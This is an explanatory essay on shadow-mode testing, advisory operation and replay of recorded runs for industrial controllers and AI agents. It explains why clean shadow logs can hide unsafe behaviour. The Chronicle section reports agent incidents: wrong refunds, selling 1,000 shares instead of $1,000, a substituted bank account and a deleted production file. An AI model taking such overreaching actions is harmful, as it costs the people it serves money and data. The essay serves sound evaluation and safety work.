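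Suppose the tobacco leaves the drum with 17.8% moisture, below the target of 18.2%. The controller recommends more water, and its model predicts 17.9%. The factory did not add water, so the next recorded value is 17.7%. The controller recommends more water again, and may do so for a hundred steps in a row. In the real drum, the water from the early steps would have raised the moisture, and a badly tuned controller might have kept adding more until it soaked the batch. Advisor mode cannot show this, because each step starts from the recorded moisture rather than the moisture that the earlier recommendations would have produced.

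Since the method produces no continuous run, Wu and colleagues score it with the process capability index, or Cpk, which is the distance from the average reading to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. Engineers typically want a value above 1.33. On 16 batches not used in the model's initial training, the predicted values had a clearly higher Cpk than the recorded ones for all three quality variables: the hot air temperature and the tobacco's moisture and temperature at the outlet.

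This is weak evidence that the controller would improve the tobacco. The controller chose each command because its model predicted a good result, and the test then scored the same model's predictions instead of real results. The predictions also leave out the random disturbances that make real readings vary, which raises Cpk even if the commands are no better. A fairer baseline would have been the same model's predictions under the factory's own commands, but the controller would still have had the advantage of choosing its commands to suit that model.

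The short predictions are another problem. The factory recorded its data once a second, while tobacco takes five to eight minutes to pass through the drum. If each prediction step is one reading, the prediction ends long before most of a command's effect reaches the outlet.

Advisor mode is more useful for checking whether individual commands make sense in states that actually occurred. When moisture fell in one batch, for example, the controller recommended clear increases in water flow, a stronger response than the recorded one. Wu and colleagues generally kept each recommendation within 10% of the recorded command. That limit keeps the model close to conditions it has data on, but it also means the results don't cover larger changes.

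### What Hitachi left for the plant trial

*Retrofitting centralized air compressor stations with end-use-aware predictive set-pressure control* (Watanabe, Kono and colleagues, 2026) had a better substitute for the plant, a simulator of the compressed-air pipes in one of Hitachi's own factories. Watanabe and colleagues, who work for Hitachi, compared the simulator with measurements from the site. Most factories keep their compressed air at a constant pressure, well above what the machines need, in case demand suddenly rises. The new controller saves energy by lowering the pressure when demand allows. If the pressure drops too low, machines stop and production may halt, so Watanabe and colleagues consider it unacceptable to test an unvalidated controller in closed loop in a working plant.

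Three stages came before any plant trial. The first was to fit the controller's models to recorded plant data and check their predictions. For the pressure at the most critical machine, which needs at least 500 kilopascals (kPa), predictions one second ahead were off by about 1.5 kPa on average.

In the second stage, the controller ran in closed loop on the pipe simulator. Demand at the critical machine, which the controller could not change, came from two hours of plant measurements, and the simulator calculated the resulting pressures. CERN's last step combined real data and a model in the same way. The average pressure setting fell from 620 kPa, equivalent to the factory's current operation, to 589 kPa. The pressure at the critical machine never fell below 565 kPa.

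In the third stage, they timed the calculation on the industrial controller that would run it in a plant. The slowest of 300 trials took 1.41 seconds, well within the six seconds or so that the compressors need to respond.

The timing results also changed the outcome of a separate simulated test with a severe surge in demand. In the original run, the pressure at the machine fell to 500.2 kPa, just above the 500 kPa limit. When the team repeated the surge with an update every two seconds, each applied 1.4 seconds late, the pressure was below the limit for 17 seconds and fell about 2 kPa below it. The team concluded that updating every two seconds requires about 2 kPa more spare pressure. But the simulator matches measurements only to within 5 to 8 kPa, so neither run shows whether the real pressure would have stayed above the limit.

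The estimated energy saving is 2.8% a year relative to the factory's current operation, or 9.3% relative to a constant 700 kPa. This estimate was calculated rather than measured, using a formula in which power falls by 8.4% for every 100 kPa reduction in pressure. The 8.4% comes from Hitachi's own compressor business, and the 2.8% follows almost directly from applying it to the 31 kPa reduction. Using a US Department of Energy figure for the effect of pressure instead gives a saving of 2.4%.

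A well-tuned conventional PI controller, a simpler form of PID, would save almost as much, an estimated 2.7%. But tuning it requires a test during which demand stays constant for about 80 seconds, which rarely happens in a running factory. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the new controller's main advantage is that it needs no such test.

According to the paper's discussion, the first stage showed that the models were usable, the second that the controller could lower the pressure safely in the simulator, even after changes to the pipes, and the third that the hardware was fast enough. Only a plant trial can confirm the actual energy use, how the controller performs over months, and whether engineers can refit the controller's model after a real change to the factory.

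A plant trial would also cover effects that the simulator omits. The real compressors load and unload in cycles, which moves the pressure by about 30 kPa every minute or two, as much as the pressure reduction that produced the 2.8% saving. The simulator also uses the controller's own models of the compressors and the storage tank, so the simulation could not expose errors in them. And it assumes that demand doesn't depend on pressure, though leaks lose less air when the pressure is lower. That assumption is cautious here, since smaller leaks would add to the saving.

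### When operators can see the advice

Some developers add a stage in which people see the controller's recommendations and decide whether to follow them. Imubit, which sells controllers for refineries and chemical plants, calls this "advisory mode" and puts it just before closed-loop control in its guide *Process control with AI, from APC to closed loop*. The controller reads live data and recommends changes but can't make them. Staff compare its recommendations with what the operators did, and operators can question its logic. Imubit suggests judging this stage by the accuracy of the predictions and the operators' confidence in the controller, but concedes that there is no universal formal benchmark.

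Advisory operation is no longer pure shadow mode once people act on the advice. If an operator opens a steam valve because the controller recommended it, the next temperature reading partly reflects the controller's choice. The controller is then part of a closed loop that includes the operator. Wu's "advisor mode" is still pure shadow mode, despite its name, because the batches were finished before the controller gave any advice.

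Showing operators the controller's advice also makes it harder to interpret how often they agree with it. If their actions match its recommendations 95% of the time, they may have reached the same decisions independently, or they may have followed the screen. The plant's record also shows the results of only the advice they followed. If they rejected the strangest 5% of recommendations, the record doesn't show what those would have done, and in closed loop the controller would carry them out.

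Advisory operation lets engineers see what happens when operators follow the controller's advice, which shadow mode cannot do. Engineers can get evidence from both modes by hiding the recommendations at first and showing them later. They can also ask operators to record what they intend to do before seeing the controller's recommendation.

### What official guidance recommends

The most relevant official document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the US. Operational technology means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The voluntary principles cover machine learning, language models and AI agents.

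CISA recommends starting on purpose-built test infrastructure, where simple, low-fidelity tests allow quick changes. As the system matures, operators can move to more realistic setups that include real hardware but are still separate from production. They should continue testing in production only after sufficient testing elsewhere. This resembles CERN's progression from pure simulation to a loop that includes the PLC. Elsewhere, CISA gives the example of a maintenance system that can read plant data but not change anything, though its passage on testing doesn't mention shadow mode.

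CISA advises plants to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also advises them to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation and to be able to switch back to either that or manual control. But CISA warns that operators who rely too much on AI can miss critical information and lose the skills to run equipment by hand, which would weaken both advisory operation and manual fallback.

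CISA's guidance also favors designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system without giving that system persistent access to the plant's network. This is enough for a candidate controller in shadow mode. A live controller on an outside server, like CERN's, also has to send commands back, and an attacker could use that return path. Testing in shadow mode doesn't show whether the return path is secure, because shadow mode doesn't use it.

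CISA is most cautious about language models. It says they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can produce plausible but false information.

In May 2026, the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance on AI agents jointly with CISA and other agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance concerns IT systems more than industrial equipment, but it recommends a similar progression. Developers should test an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before putting it into production. Organisations should then increase its access and autonomy in phases, using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend them or roll them back. For now, the agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

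### From records to a limited live trial

These cases and guidelines suggest four successive stages of testing. The candidate's commands have no effect in the first two stages, change a model in the third, and change the plant in the fourth.

| Stage | Where the inputs come from | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Stored plant data | Inaccurate predictions, and commands that an expert would reject |
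| Shadow | Live plant data | Late or missing data, broken connections, and odd commands under current conditions |
| Reactive model | A simulation, often with real weather or demand | Overshoot, instability and errors that build up over time, if the model is accurate enough |
| Limited live trial | The plant as it responds to the candidate | Effects that the model leaves out |

None of the teams followed exactly this order. CERN began with a reactive model, moved to shadow mode, and then returned to the model with live data. Wu and colleagues went no further than testing on recorded data. Hitachi plans to go from the simulator and the hardware test to a supervised trial in the factory, without a separate shadow stage.

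That trial would start out almost as restrictive as shadow mode, because the controller could not set the pressure much below its current level. Engineers would then lower the limit gradually, checking each time that the critical machine still had pressure to spare. The proposed final limit is about 580 kPa, compared with the current 620. If a sensor or the calculation failed, or a prediction was too far off, the pressure setting would return to its old constant value.

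Falling back to the old setting takes a single command, but the air pressure takes longer to recover. In the simulated surge, pressure at the critical machine fell by about 2 kPa a second, while the compressors could raise pressure in the storage tank by only 0.34 kPa a second on average. The fallback could not keep up with such a surge, so the controller has to hold enough spare pressure before a surge begins.

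## The argument for transfer, and why a record stops fitting once the tested system acts

At CERN, shadow mode was one step between a simulation and a live controller. With AI agents, it could carry more of the weight. A shop could run its refund agent on real customer messages for a month, log what the agent would have done, and have staff check the log. If they found no serious errors, they would conclude that the agent was safe to put in charge. That conclusion rests on four premises:

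1. The agent would have received the same inputs if it had been in charge.
2. The agent treats test inputs as it would treat live ones.
3. The recorded cases are representative of the cases to come.
4. The staff have a reliable standard for judging the agent's outputs.

If all four hold, the log contains what the agent would have done in service. The remaining doubt is statistical, and a longer run reduces it. The argument is attractive because nobody has to understand how the agent works or build a model of the shop's customers, both of which are hard.

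If any premise fails, an unsafe agent can produce a log that shows no problems. This section examines the first premise, independence of inputs, and later sections examine the other three.

### Monitors, controllers and agents

The monitor on the leaking tank satisfies independence of inputs, because its sensors give the same readings whether or not anyone hears the alarm.

The case is harder when operators act on the alarms. Suppose a monitor watches a pump for bearing wear. In shadow mode, it logs an alarm at 10:00 that nobody sees. The pump keeps running at full speed, and the bearing fails at 16:00. The log is good evidence that the monitor would have given six hours' warning. In service, though, an operator would have slowed the pump soon after 10:00, and every later reading would have been different. The lower vibration might have cleared the alarm while the bearing was still damaged,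 or the speed change might have set off a second alarm. A second alarm is plausible because the steel-industry twins reacted ten times to harmless changes in settings.

A shadow run is therefore a fair test of this monitor up to the first alarm that someone would have acted on. It can't show how the monitor behaves after that, or whether slowing the pump helps. The monitor is also harder to grade once it is live. If the operator saves the bearing, the record contains an alarm and no failure, just as it would after a false alarm.

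From the first step where a controller or an agent acts differently from the incumbent, later events depend on its actions, so the incumbent's record no longer fits. This happens even if no one responds to an alarm.

### A video player that affected its own download speed

Independence can also fail where it seems safe to assume. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) studies the programs that choose picture quality in video streaming. A player downloads a video in short chunks and picks a quality for each one. Higher-quality chunks are larger files, and the video stalls if chunks arrive too slowly. Developers often test a new program by replaying download speeds recorded from real viewers, which assumes that speed is a property of the network that the program can't affect. The paper calls this the "exogenous trace" assumption, and it is the same condition as independence of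 inputs.

The assumption is wrong because a connection takes time to reach full speed. A small file may finish downloading before then, so a program that picks small files can record lower speeds than the connection could deliver.

The team tested the assumption on more than ten months of data from Puffer, a streaming service that assigns viewers to programs at random. Random assignment should give each program the same mix of connections, yet the recorded speeds differed between programs. The team then used the records of one program, BOLA2, to predict how many seconds of video another program, BBA, would keep in reserve. For each chunk, the replay applied a simple formula:

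reserve after = max(0, reserve before − file size / recorded speed) + length of the chunk

The predictions were closer to BOLA2's real results than to BBA's. Replacing the formula with a neural network gave similar predictions, because the network still relied on BOLA2's speeds.

This bias could have led a developer to reject a good program. The team tuned a third program, BOLA1, and replay predicted that the tuned version would stall 1.34 times as often as BBA. When they deployed it on Puffer, it stalled 0.7 times as often.

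Their own method, CausalSim, first estimates the hidden state of the connection, such as its capacity, and then works out what speed the new program's choices would have produced. Its errors in predicting stall rates were at most 28%, compared with 49% to 68% for the formula. But CausalSim needs data from a randomised trial of several programs, which a plant with one controller or a shop with one way of handling refunds doesn't have.

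### How soon an agent leaves the record

In the streaming data, the speeds from replay were somewhat wrong. With an agent, the record can stop applying altogether, because it contains no result for a lookup the incumbent never made.

Suppose a candidate has a 95% chance of matching the record at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance that it completes a 50-step record without diverging is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. On average, it matches 17.5 steps before it diverges or the record ends.

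| Agreement at each step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Average steps before divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 9.0 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 17.5 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 39.1 |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 48.7 |

Real disagreements probably aren't independent. If they cluster in difficult cases, more records will run to the end than the table suggests, but those will mostly be easy cases. A success rate calculated only from records that run to the end would then be too high.

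*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured divergence on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. One model started each task. Gonuguntla then rebuilt the situation from 30% or 70% of the way through its run in a fresh copy of the environment and let a different model take over. As a control, the original model also continued from the same point.

After an early handover, the new model's first command differed from the recorded one 74% of the time when a stronger model took over and 77% of the time when a weaker one did. In the controls, the first command differed 35% and 6% of the time. Only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps after an early handover still fitted the new run, compared with 34% to 39% after a late one. One of the two models eventually diverged from its own record in more than 90% of the controls, although Gonuguntla had chosen the setting meant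 to make output repeatable.

Gonuguntla also used the new model's own complete run on each task to predict whether a handover would succeed. This method missed all three successes and predicted two that did not occur. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The models were also small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, so stronger agents might agree more often. The measure also counts any change in a command's text as a divergence, even if the command does the same thing.

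### Compounding error

A harmless divergence has little effect, but a mistake can lead to more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses programs that learn a task by copying an expert. If such a program makes a mistake with probability ε at each step of the expert's record, it makes *T*ε mistakes on average over a record of *T* steps. When the program performs the task itself, the average can be as high as *T*²ε.

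The extra factor of *T* appears because one mistake can put the program in a situation the expert never reached. The program has had no practice there, so it may get every remaining step wrong. With 50 steps and an error rate of 1%, the program averages half a mistake per run on the record, while the upper limit in service is 25. If it gets every step wrong after its first mistake, the average in service is about 11. Doubling the length of the task doubles the average on the record and quadruples the upper limit in service.

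This worst case arises only when mistakes are hard to undo. Ross and colleagues also proved a milder limit on the extra cost, *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. For the refund agent, *u* is close to zero for a needless lookup but large for a payment to the wrong person.

The milder limit depends on ε, the error rate in situations that the program itself reaches, but a shadow log of the expert's work covers only situations that the expert reached. Ross and colleagues got the missing data by letting the program act and recording what the expert would have done in each situation. They did this in video games, where a crash does no harm.

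### Correcting the record with statistics

Researchers have also tried to correct mathematically for the difference between the candidate and the incumbent. This field is called *off-policy evaluation*, where a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions.

Testing against a record works well for single choices made at random. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) used data from Yahoo's front page, where the site picked the main story at random from about 20 articles for some visitors. To test a new selection program, they ran it on each of these logged visits. If the program chose the article the visitor had been shown, they counted whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise, they discarded the visit. Because the site had chosen at random, the remaining visits were a fair sample. In a log of about 40 million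 events, the estimated click rates were very close to those in live traffic.

The random choice is essential. Suppose the shop's incumbent grants refunds only when the evidence is strong, and a careless candidate grants them to everyone. The two agree only where the incumbent granted a refund, so if the shop keeps only those cases, every refund the candidate grants looks justified.

Discarding visits also creates a problem for programs that learn as they go. According to *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014), a news story stays active for a few hours to two days. A program that receives one visit in 20 has far fewer visits in that time to learn which stories are popular. A longer log doesn't help, because it adds different stories.

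The method becomes impractical when a task takes several steps. With 20 options at each step, the candidate matches a random choice one time in 20, and five in a row one time in 3.2 million. Only records that match at every step can be used, so 40 million five-step records would leave about a dozen.

*Importance sampling* keeps all the records but weights them differently. Each record's weight is the probability that the candidate would have made the recorded choices, divided by the probability that the incumbent would have made them. This weight is the product of the ratios for each step. If the candidate is twice as likely as the incumbent to make each of five choices, the record has a weight of 32. After 50 such choices, the weight is about a quadrillion, and a handful of records determine the result.

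*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the variance of the weights is 2.8 for four steps, 256 for 16 and 5.8 billion for 64. When the variance was estimated from 100,000 simulated runs, it came out lower for 64 steps than for 32. The runs with enormous weights were too rare to appear in the sample, so the 64-step estimate looked more stable than the 32-step one even though it was less reliable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that the variance still grows exponentially even if the logged choices were uniformly random, when the candidate always makes the same choice in the same situation.

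The same problem arises in work on language models. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), a paper on training agents on stored trajectories, considers correcting each step separately. This keeps the weights manageable, but it corrects only the action at each step, and the history before that action still comes from the old model. Correcting the histories as well brings back the long product of ratios.

*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that if the logging agent never takes some action in some situation, collecting more of its logs need not bring the estimate closer to the truth. This problem is worst for an agent that writes free text, because the logging agent would almost never have written exactly what the candidate writes. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids the ratios by training a model to simulate the environment's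 responses, so the result depends on the simulation.

### Shadow mode in cars

Walther Wachenfeld and Hermann Winner, engineers at the Technical University of Darmstadt, proposed a form of shadow mode for cars called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) developed it further. A human or an earlier automated system drives the real car, while the candidate system receives the same sensor data and drives a virtual car in a virtual copy of the road.

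The sensor data stops fitting the virtual car once it separates from the real one. If the virtual car moves into the left lane and the real one stays in the right, the sensors still measure every distance from the right lane. Wang recalculates the positions of other road users from the virtual car's point of view. Each virtual car has a limited "lifetime", and a "birth cycle" governs when new ones start, so the method replaces one long drive with many short ones.

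Recalculating positions doesn't change how other drivers behave. A car approaching in the left lane would have braked for a real car that pulled out in front of it. Nobody pulled out in the recording, so the approaching car keeps its speed and may appear to hit the virtual car. Replay can therefore produce false failures as well as false passes. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced a driving benchmark built from recorded traffic, cites earlier work on closed-loop simulation in which most interventions happened because recorded vehicles did not react, for example when they drove into the tested car.

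### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Self-driving research has the most evidence on how well open-loop tests predict closed-loop results, because researchers can run the same software both ways in a simulator. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested 45 models trained to steer a simulated car. It measured how far each model's steering differed from an expert's on recorded drives, then let the model drive. Among the half with the smallest steering errors, the correlation between error and success rate was only 0.39 in magnitude, where 1 would be perfect. Two models had similar average errors, but one completed most of its trials and the other crashed in all of them, usually because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way.

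In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found an even worse relationship between open-loop and closed-loop scores on the nuPlan benchmark. The open-loop score measures how closely a planned path follows the human driver's over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores cover collisions, progress and comfort, with other cars either following their recorded paths or reacting to the tested car. All scores run from 0 to 100.

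| Driver | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, an old car-following rule | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| The human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner tested, yet it received no information about other cars. It extended the car's recent motion along the centre of the lane, which is usually close to what a human does. In closed loop, its small errors accumulated and could take the car off the road.

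The human's path also scored lower once the other cars could react, because it had fitted the way the real cars moved. Part of that drop may come from the simulation, since the reacting cars follow the IDM rule and don't behave like real drivers. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may also give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. However, IDM beats PDM-Open by a similar margin in recorded traffic, where it doesn't have that advantage.

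Later studies tried to find better open-loop scores. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of one driving system on harder simulated routes. The two most promising scores from 2018, which had correlated with success at about 0.65, correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with a broader measure of driving quality. A new score, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. But in a small test with a real remote-controlled car on longer routes, plain error predicted driving quality better than the new score.

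*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for different systems. Distance from the human's path was still a poor guide to closed-loop performance, and the system with the smallest error had the second-worst closed-loop driving score of seven. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, was a much better guide, and its ranking of eight systems had a correlation of 0.90 with their closed-loop ranking. NAVSIM simulates four seconds of the planned path among recorded traffic and scores the system on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. One very cautious system came third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop testing, which deducts points for slow driving.

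The comparison suggests that checking whether an action would have caused harm is more informative than checking whether it matched the human's, though eight systems is a small sample. Aich and colleagues also found that, on their 82 variants, NAVSIM's score predicted driving less well than their own score did.

Open-loop scores may also be more useful for comparing versions of one system. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), the self-driving company Waymo increased the computing power used to train one family of models. Open-loop errors and closed-loop failures both fell in a regular pattern. But this relationship may depend on changing little else. In Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues' *Closing the Loop* (2025), some models that predict other cars' movements led to equally good or better driving with up to 86% of their parameters removed.

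Even a perfect correlation would only rank the candidates correctly, without showing that the best one is safe enough to deploy. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real records and one in which the surroundings react.

### Tests for which a record is still valid

Until the candidate diverges from the record, replay gives it the inputs it would have had in service. Its first divergent action is also a fair test, because the candidate chose it on valid inputs. If the refund agent approves a payment to a fraudster, the shop can count that as a failure without knowing what would have happened next. A shadow run can therefore give strong evidence that an agent is unsafe, even when a clean run is weak evidence that it is safe.

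Replay also works for single decisions. If all the evidence is already in the file and the agent only has to answer yes or no, no later input depends on its answer. For this reason, Gonuguntla accepts replay when a system chooses which model should answer a single question, and objects only when the choice comes in the middle of a longer task.

A record remains valid for inputs that the candidate can't affect, such as the weather at CERN or customers' opening messages to the shop. Customers' replies depend on what the agent wrote, so the recorded replies may not fit what the candidate writes. Even the number of opening messages could change if poor answers led people to write in again.

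Testers can also restore the recorded history after each divergence and ask the candidate for its next action, as the cigarette factory's advisor mode did. A 50-step record then yields 50 decisions to check, but all of them come from situations that the incumbent created. Testers can instead stop at the divergence, pass control to a reactive simulator, or treat the divergence as an error. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, takes the last approach, so it fails an agent that finds a valid route missing from the record.

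Better records can reduce the problem. Codevilla and colleagues added drives in which they disturbed the expert's steering, so the data included recoveries from mistakes. The correlation with driving success rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Adding views from cameras angled to the left and right, which resemble what a car sees when it points the wrong way, raised it to 0.77. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be records in which the incumbent looked up the wrong order or misread a message and then corrected the mistake.

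## Replaying recorded runs through an AI agent

Testers can try a new agent on a recorded run in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens when the agent makes a call that isn't in the record.

Suppose a customer tells the shop that the kettle in order A arrived broken and asks for the $40 back. The incumbent looked up order A, read the refund policy, refunded the $40 and told the customer. The candidate gets the same message but looks up the customer first. The customer's account, unlike the order, shows that a colleague gave this customer $40 in store credit for the same kettle the day before. The incumbent's refund therefore compensated the customer a second time, which the candidate's first step could have prevented.

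| Method | What stays fixed | What the customer lookup returns |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate only the next response | The whole recorded history | Nothing, because the tester discards the call and supplies the recorded lookup of order A |
| Rerun the task on recorded tool results | The results of the recorded calls | An error, a near match or an invented account, because no stored result exists |
| Run chosen parts live | Whatever the tester takes from the record | The real account, if the tester connects the right copy of the database |
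| Mirror live requests and block writes | The incumbent's control over what changes in the shop | The customer's current account |

### Regenerating only the next response

In the simplest method, the tester asks the candidate for one response at a time. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, covered in the next section, applies this method to real conversations. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the procedure for agents that operate phone apps. At each step, the model receives the recorded actions and screens up to that point and proposes its next action. The tester checks first whether the proposal is the same type of action as the recorded one (a tap, for example), and then whether it matches exactly. The next step again uses the recorded actions and screens, whatever the model proposed.

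In the refund case, the customer lookup counts as a mismatch. The tester then shows the candidate the lookup of order A as if it had made that lookup itself. By the third step, the history contains an order and a policy that both support a refund, so the candidate may well pay it. The log would then contain a wrong payment that the candidate probably would not have made in service, where it would have seen the store credit first.

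Scoring an agent against a single recorded run also penalises other valid ways of doing the task. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) therefore treats success on recorded tasks as a lower bound on live success, and cites an agent that scored 12% on recorded tasks and 36% in live testing. *UItron* (2025) reports the same pattern and suggests that agents can recover from a wrong step in live testing, whereas a single mismatch with the recording fails the whole task.

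Scores for single steps can also be too high because a fixed dataset doesn't contain the situations the agent itself would create (*GUI-Libra*, 2026).

*ElderBench* (2026) reduces the penalty for valid alternatives by recording several people doing the same task. It merges matching screens into a graph, so an agent that leaves one person's path can continue along another's. The shop could do the same with its refund records, but the graph would help this candidate only if an earlier run had also looked up the customer.

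### Rerunning the task on recorded tool results

In the second method, the candidate carries out the whole task, and a stand-in for each tool returns the stored result. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, call this "mock replay". Their example is an agent at Oracle that investigates database failures. A newer model receives the tool results from an old investigation, and engineers compare its conclusions with the old model's at each step and at the end. Vispute and Kadam plan to test the method on 50 incidents but haven't reported results.

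Replay works as long as the candidate makes the recorded calls. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026) gives formal conditions for reusing stored results after a change to a workflow's code. The calls before the change must stay the same, the program must take the same branches and repeat its loops the same number of times, and no added or deleted step may shift the later ones. A programmer can check much of this by reading the code, but nobody can check a new model's calls beforehand because it chooses them as it runs.

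When the candidate asks for the customer's account, the replay software needs some rule for a call with no stored result:

- **Stop.** In the strict mode of *Pollard* (2026), a replay system for agents, a mismatch ends the run without calling the tool. The shop learns that the candidate wanted the customer's account, and nothing about what it would have done next.
- **Return the nearest match.** *CacheRL* (2026) tried this while training agents. In one case, a model asked for the weather in San Francisco, received the weather in San Jose, and gave a plausible but wrong answer. Such mismatches affected 17% of runs. The refund candidate might receive another customer's account, with no store credit on it.
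- **Invent a result.** *GroupTravelBench* (2026) finds the eight most similar stored calls and has a language model write a plausible response in the same format. An invented account would probably look ordinary. The candidate would then pay the refund, and the shop would blame it for missing a credit that it never had a chance to see.
- **Run the call for real.** Pollard's hybrid mode does this and stores the new result for later.

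A recorded call can still be a bad match, because looking up an order before a refund gives a different result from looking it up afterwards. *TVCACHE* (2026) reuses a result only if all the earlier calls also match, though it can ignore calls that change nothing. Otherwise, it runs the unmatched calls in a sandbox. This is safer than matching by name, but one extra write early in the run makes all the later stored results unusable.

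### Running chosen parts live

The third method takes some steps from the record and runs the others with new code. Chawla and Koul built a system for this at Microsoft, described in *Chronicle* (2026). The system records the input and output of each model call, tool call and routing decision, and a developer then chooses which to run live. Its main purpose is to turn an incident into a test that developers can rerun whenever they change the code.

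Chawla and Koul tested it on six recorded incidents. In one, an agent used an order number as the refund amount. In another, a customer asked to sell about $1,000 of stock, and the agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The others involved the wrong currency, too many email recipients, a substituted bank account and a deleted production file. The fix for each incident was a guard, such as a cap on refunds.

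The test takes the first model call from the record, so the tool receives the same bad request as before. The tool then runs live with its current code, followed by the second model call. In all six incidents, the test caught the recorded unsafe action when the guard was missing. It passed the guarded code and a version with a harmless edit.

Replaying everything from the record was useless for this purpose because the tool's code never runs. The recorded result contains the oversized refund whether or not anyone has added a cap, so the test failed the unguarded code, the fix and the harmless edit alike.

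Chawla and Koul also made 192 altered versions of the guards, each with one small change, such as "greater than" becoming "greater than or equal to". Chronicle's tests detected 51 of them, and replaying everything detected none. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have detected them. For example, a refund cap raised from $100 to $1,000 would still block a recorded request for $48,000.

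That leaves 82 alterations that changed the guard's behaviour on the recorded input, and the tests detected 51 of them. The other 31 changed details that the tests deliberately ignored, such as a status label, and the guard still blocked the recorded unsafe action in all 31 cases. But a recording of one bad refund gives little evidence of how the guard would treat a different one.

The six-out-of-six result is weaker than it looks, because Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and checks together. The models were also simulated, with fixed outputs. Chronicle therefore shows how to test new tool code against an old model's request, but the shop wants to test a new model against its existing tools.

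Chronicle could run the new model live and take the tool results from the record, but it matches results by the tool's name and how many times the agent has used it. If the recorded run looked up order A first and the new model looked up order B first, the new model would receive the record for order A. Chronicle raises an error if the new model uses a tool more often than in the recorded run, but not if it uses the tools in a different order.

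The shop could instead run the customer lookup live, but today's database includes the incumbent's $40 payment. A candidate that sees that payment will refuse a second refund, even if it would have missed the store credit. A fair test needs the database as it was before the incumbent acted.

### How often a recorded run replays exactly

One way to restore an earlier state is to start with a fresh copy of the environment and repeat the recorded actions. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, using runs on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that Gonuguntla used. They wanted to restart an agent from different points in a failed run and see where its chance of success fell. After each recorded command, they checked whether the printed output, the return code (which indicates success or an error) and the changed files matched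 those from the original run.

Of 94 trajectories, 70 (74%) replayed exactly. The rate for a second, smaller model was 72%. A replay could count as exact despite some differences, because 26 rules masked things like timestamps and temporary file names, and the comparison could accept the same lines of output in a different order.

In 22 of the 24 failures, the first mismatch was in the commands' printed output, which included values that change from run to run, such as random tokens, automatically generated names, or lists in no fixed order. Half of the failures had appeared by about step 17. Shen and colleagues discarded these trajectories because restarting from a slightly different state would mean measuring a different history.

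Gonuguntla had reported a far higher rate on the same benchmark, with 707 of 708 reconstructions matching, but had compared only return codes. The first mismatch was a return code in only one of Shen and colleagues' 24 failures, so most of those trajectories might have passed Gonuguntla's check.

The stricter check is worth doing only if the differences matter. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, examined this by replaying 71 failed runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps. With the original runs' stated settings, they reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the grade in 42 cases. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, the number rose to 68.

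In 25 of the 29 cases that failed without the reset, the output first differed in a message about an expired login token. Liu and Lu let the rest of the recorded commands run anyway, and 24 of the 25 ended with the right database changes and grade, while the other ran out of time. The different message could not change a fixed list of commands, but an agent would read it and might respond to it. The other four cases had matching output and grades but left different data in the database.

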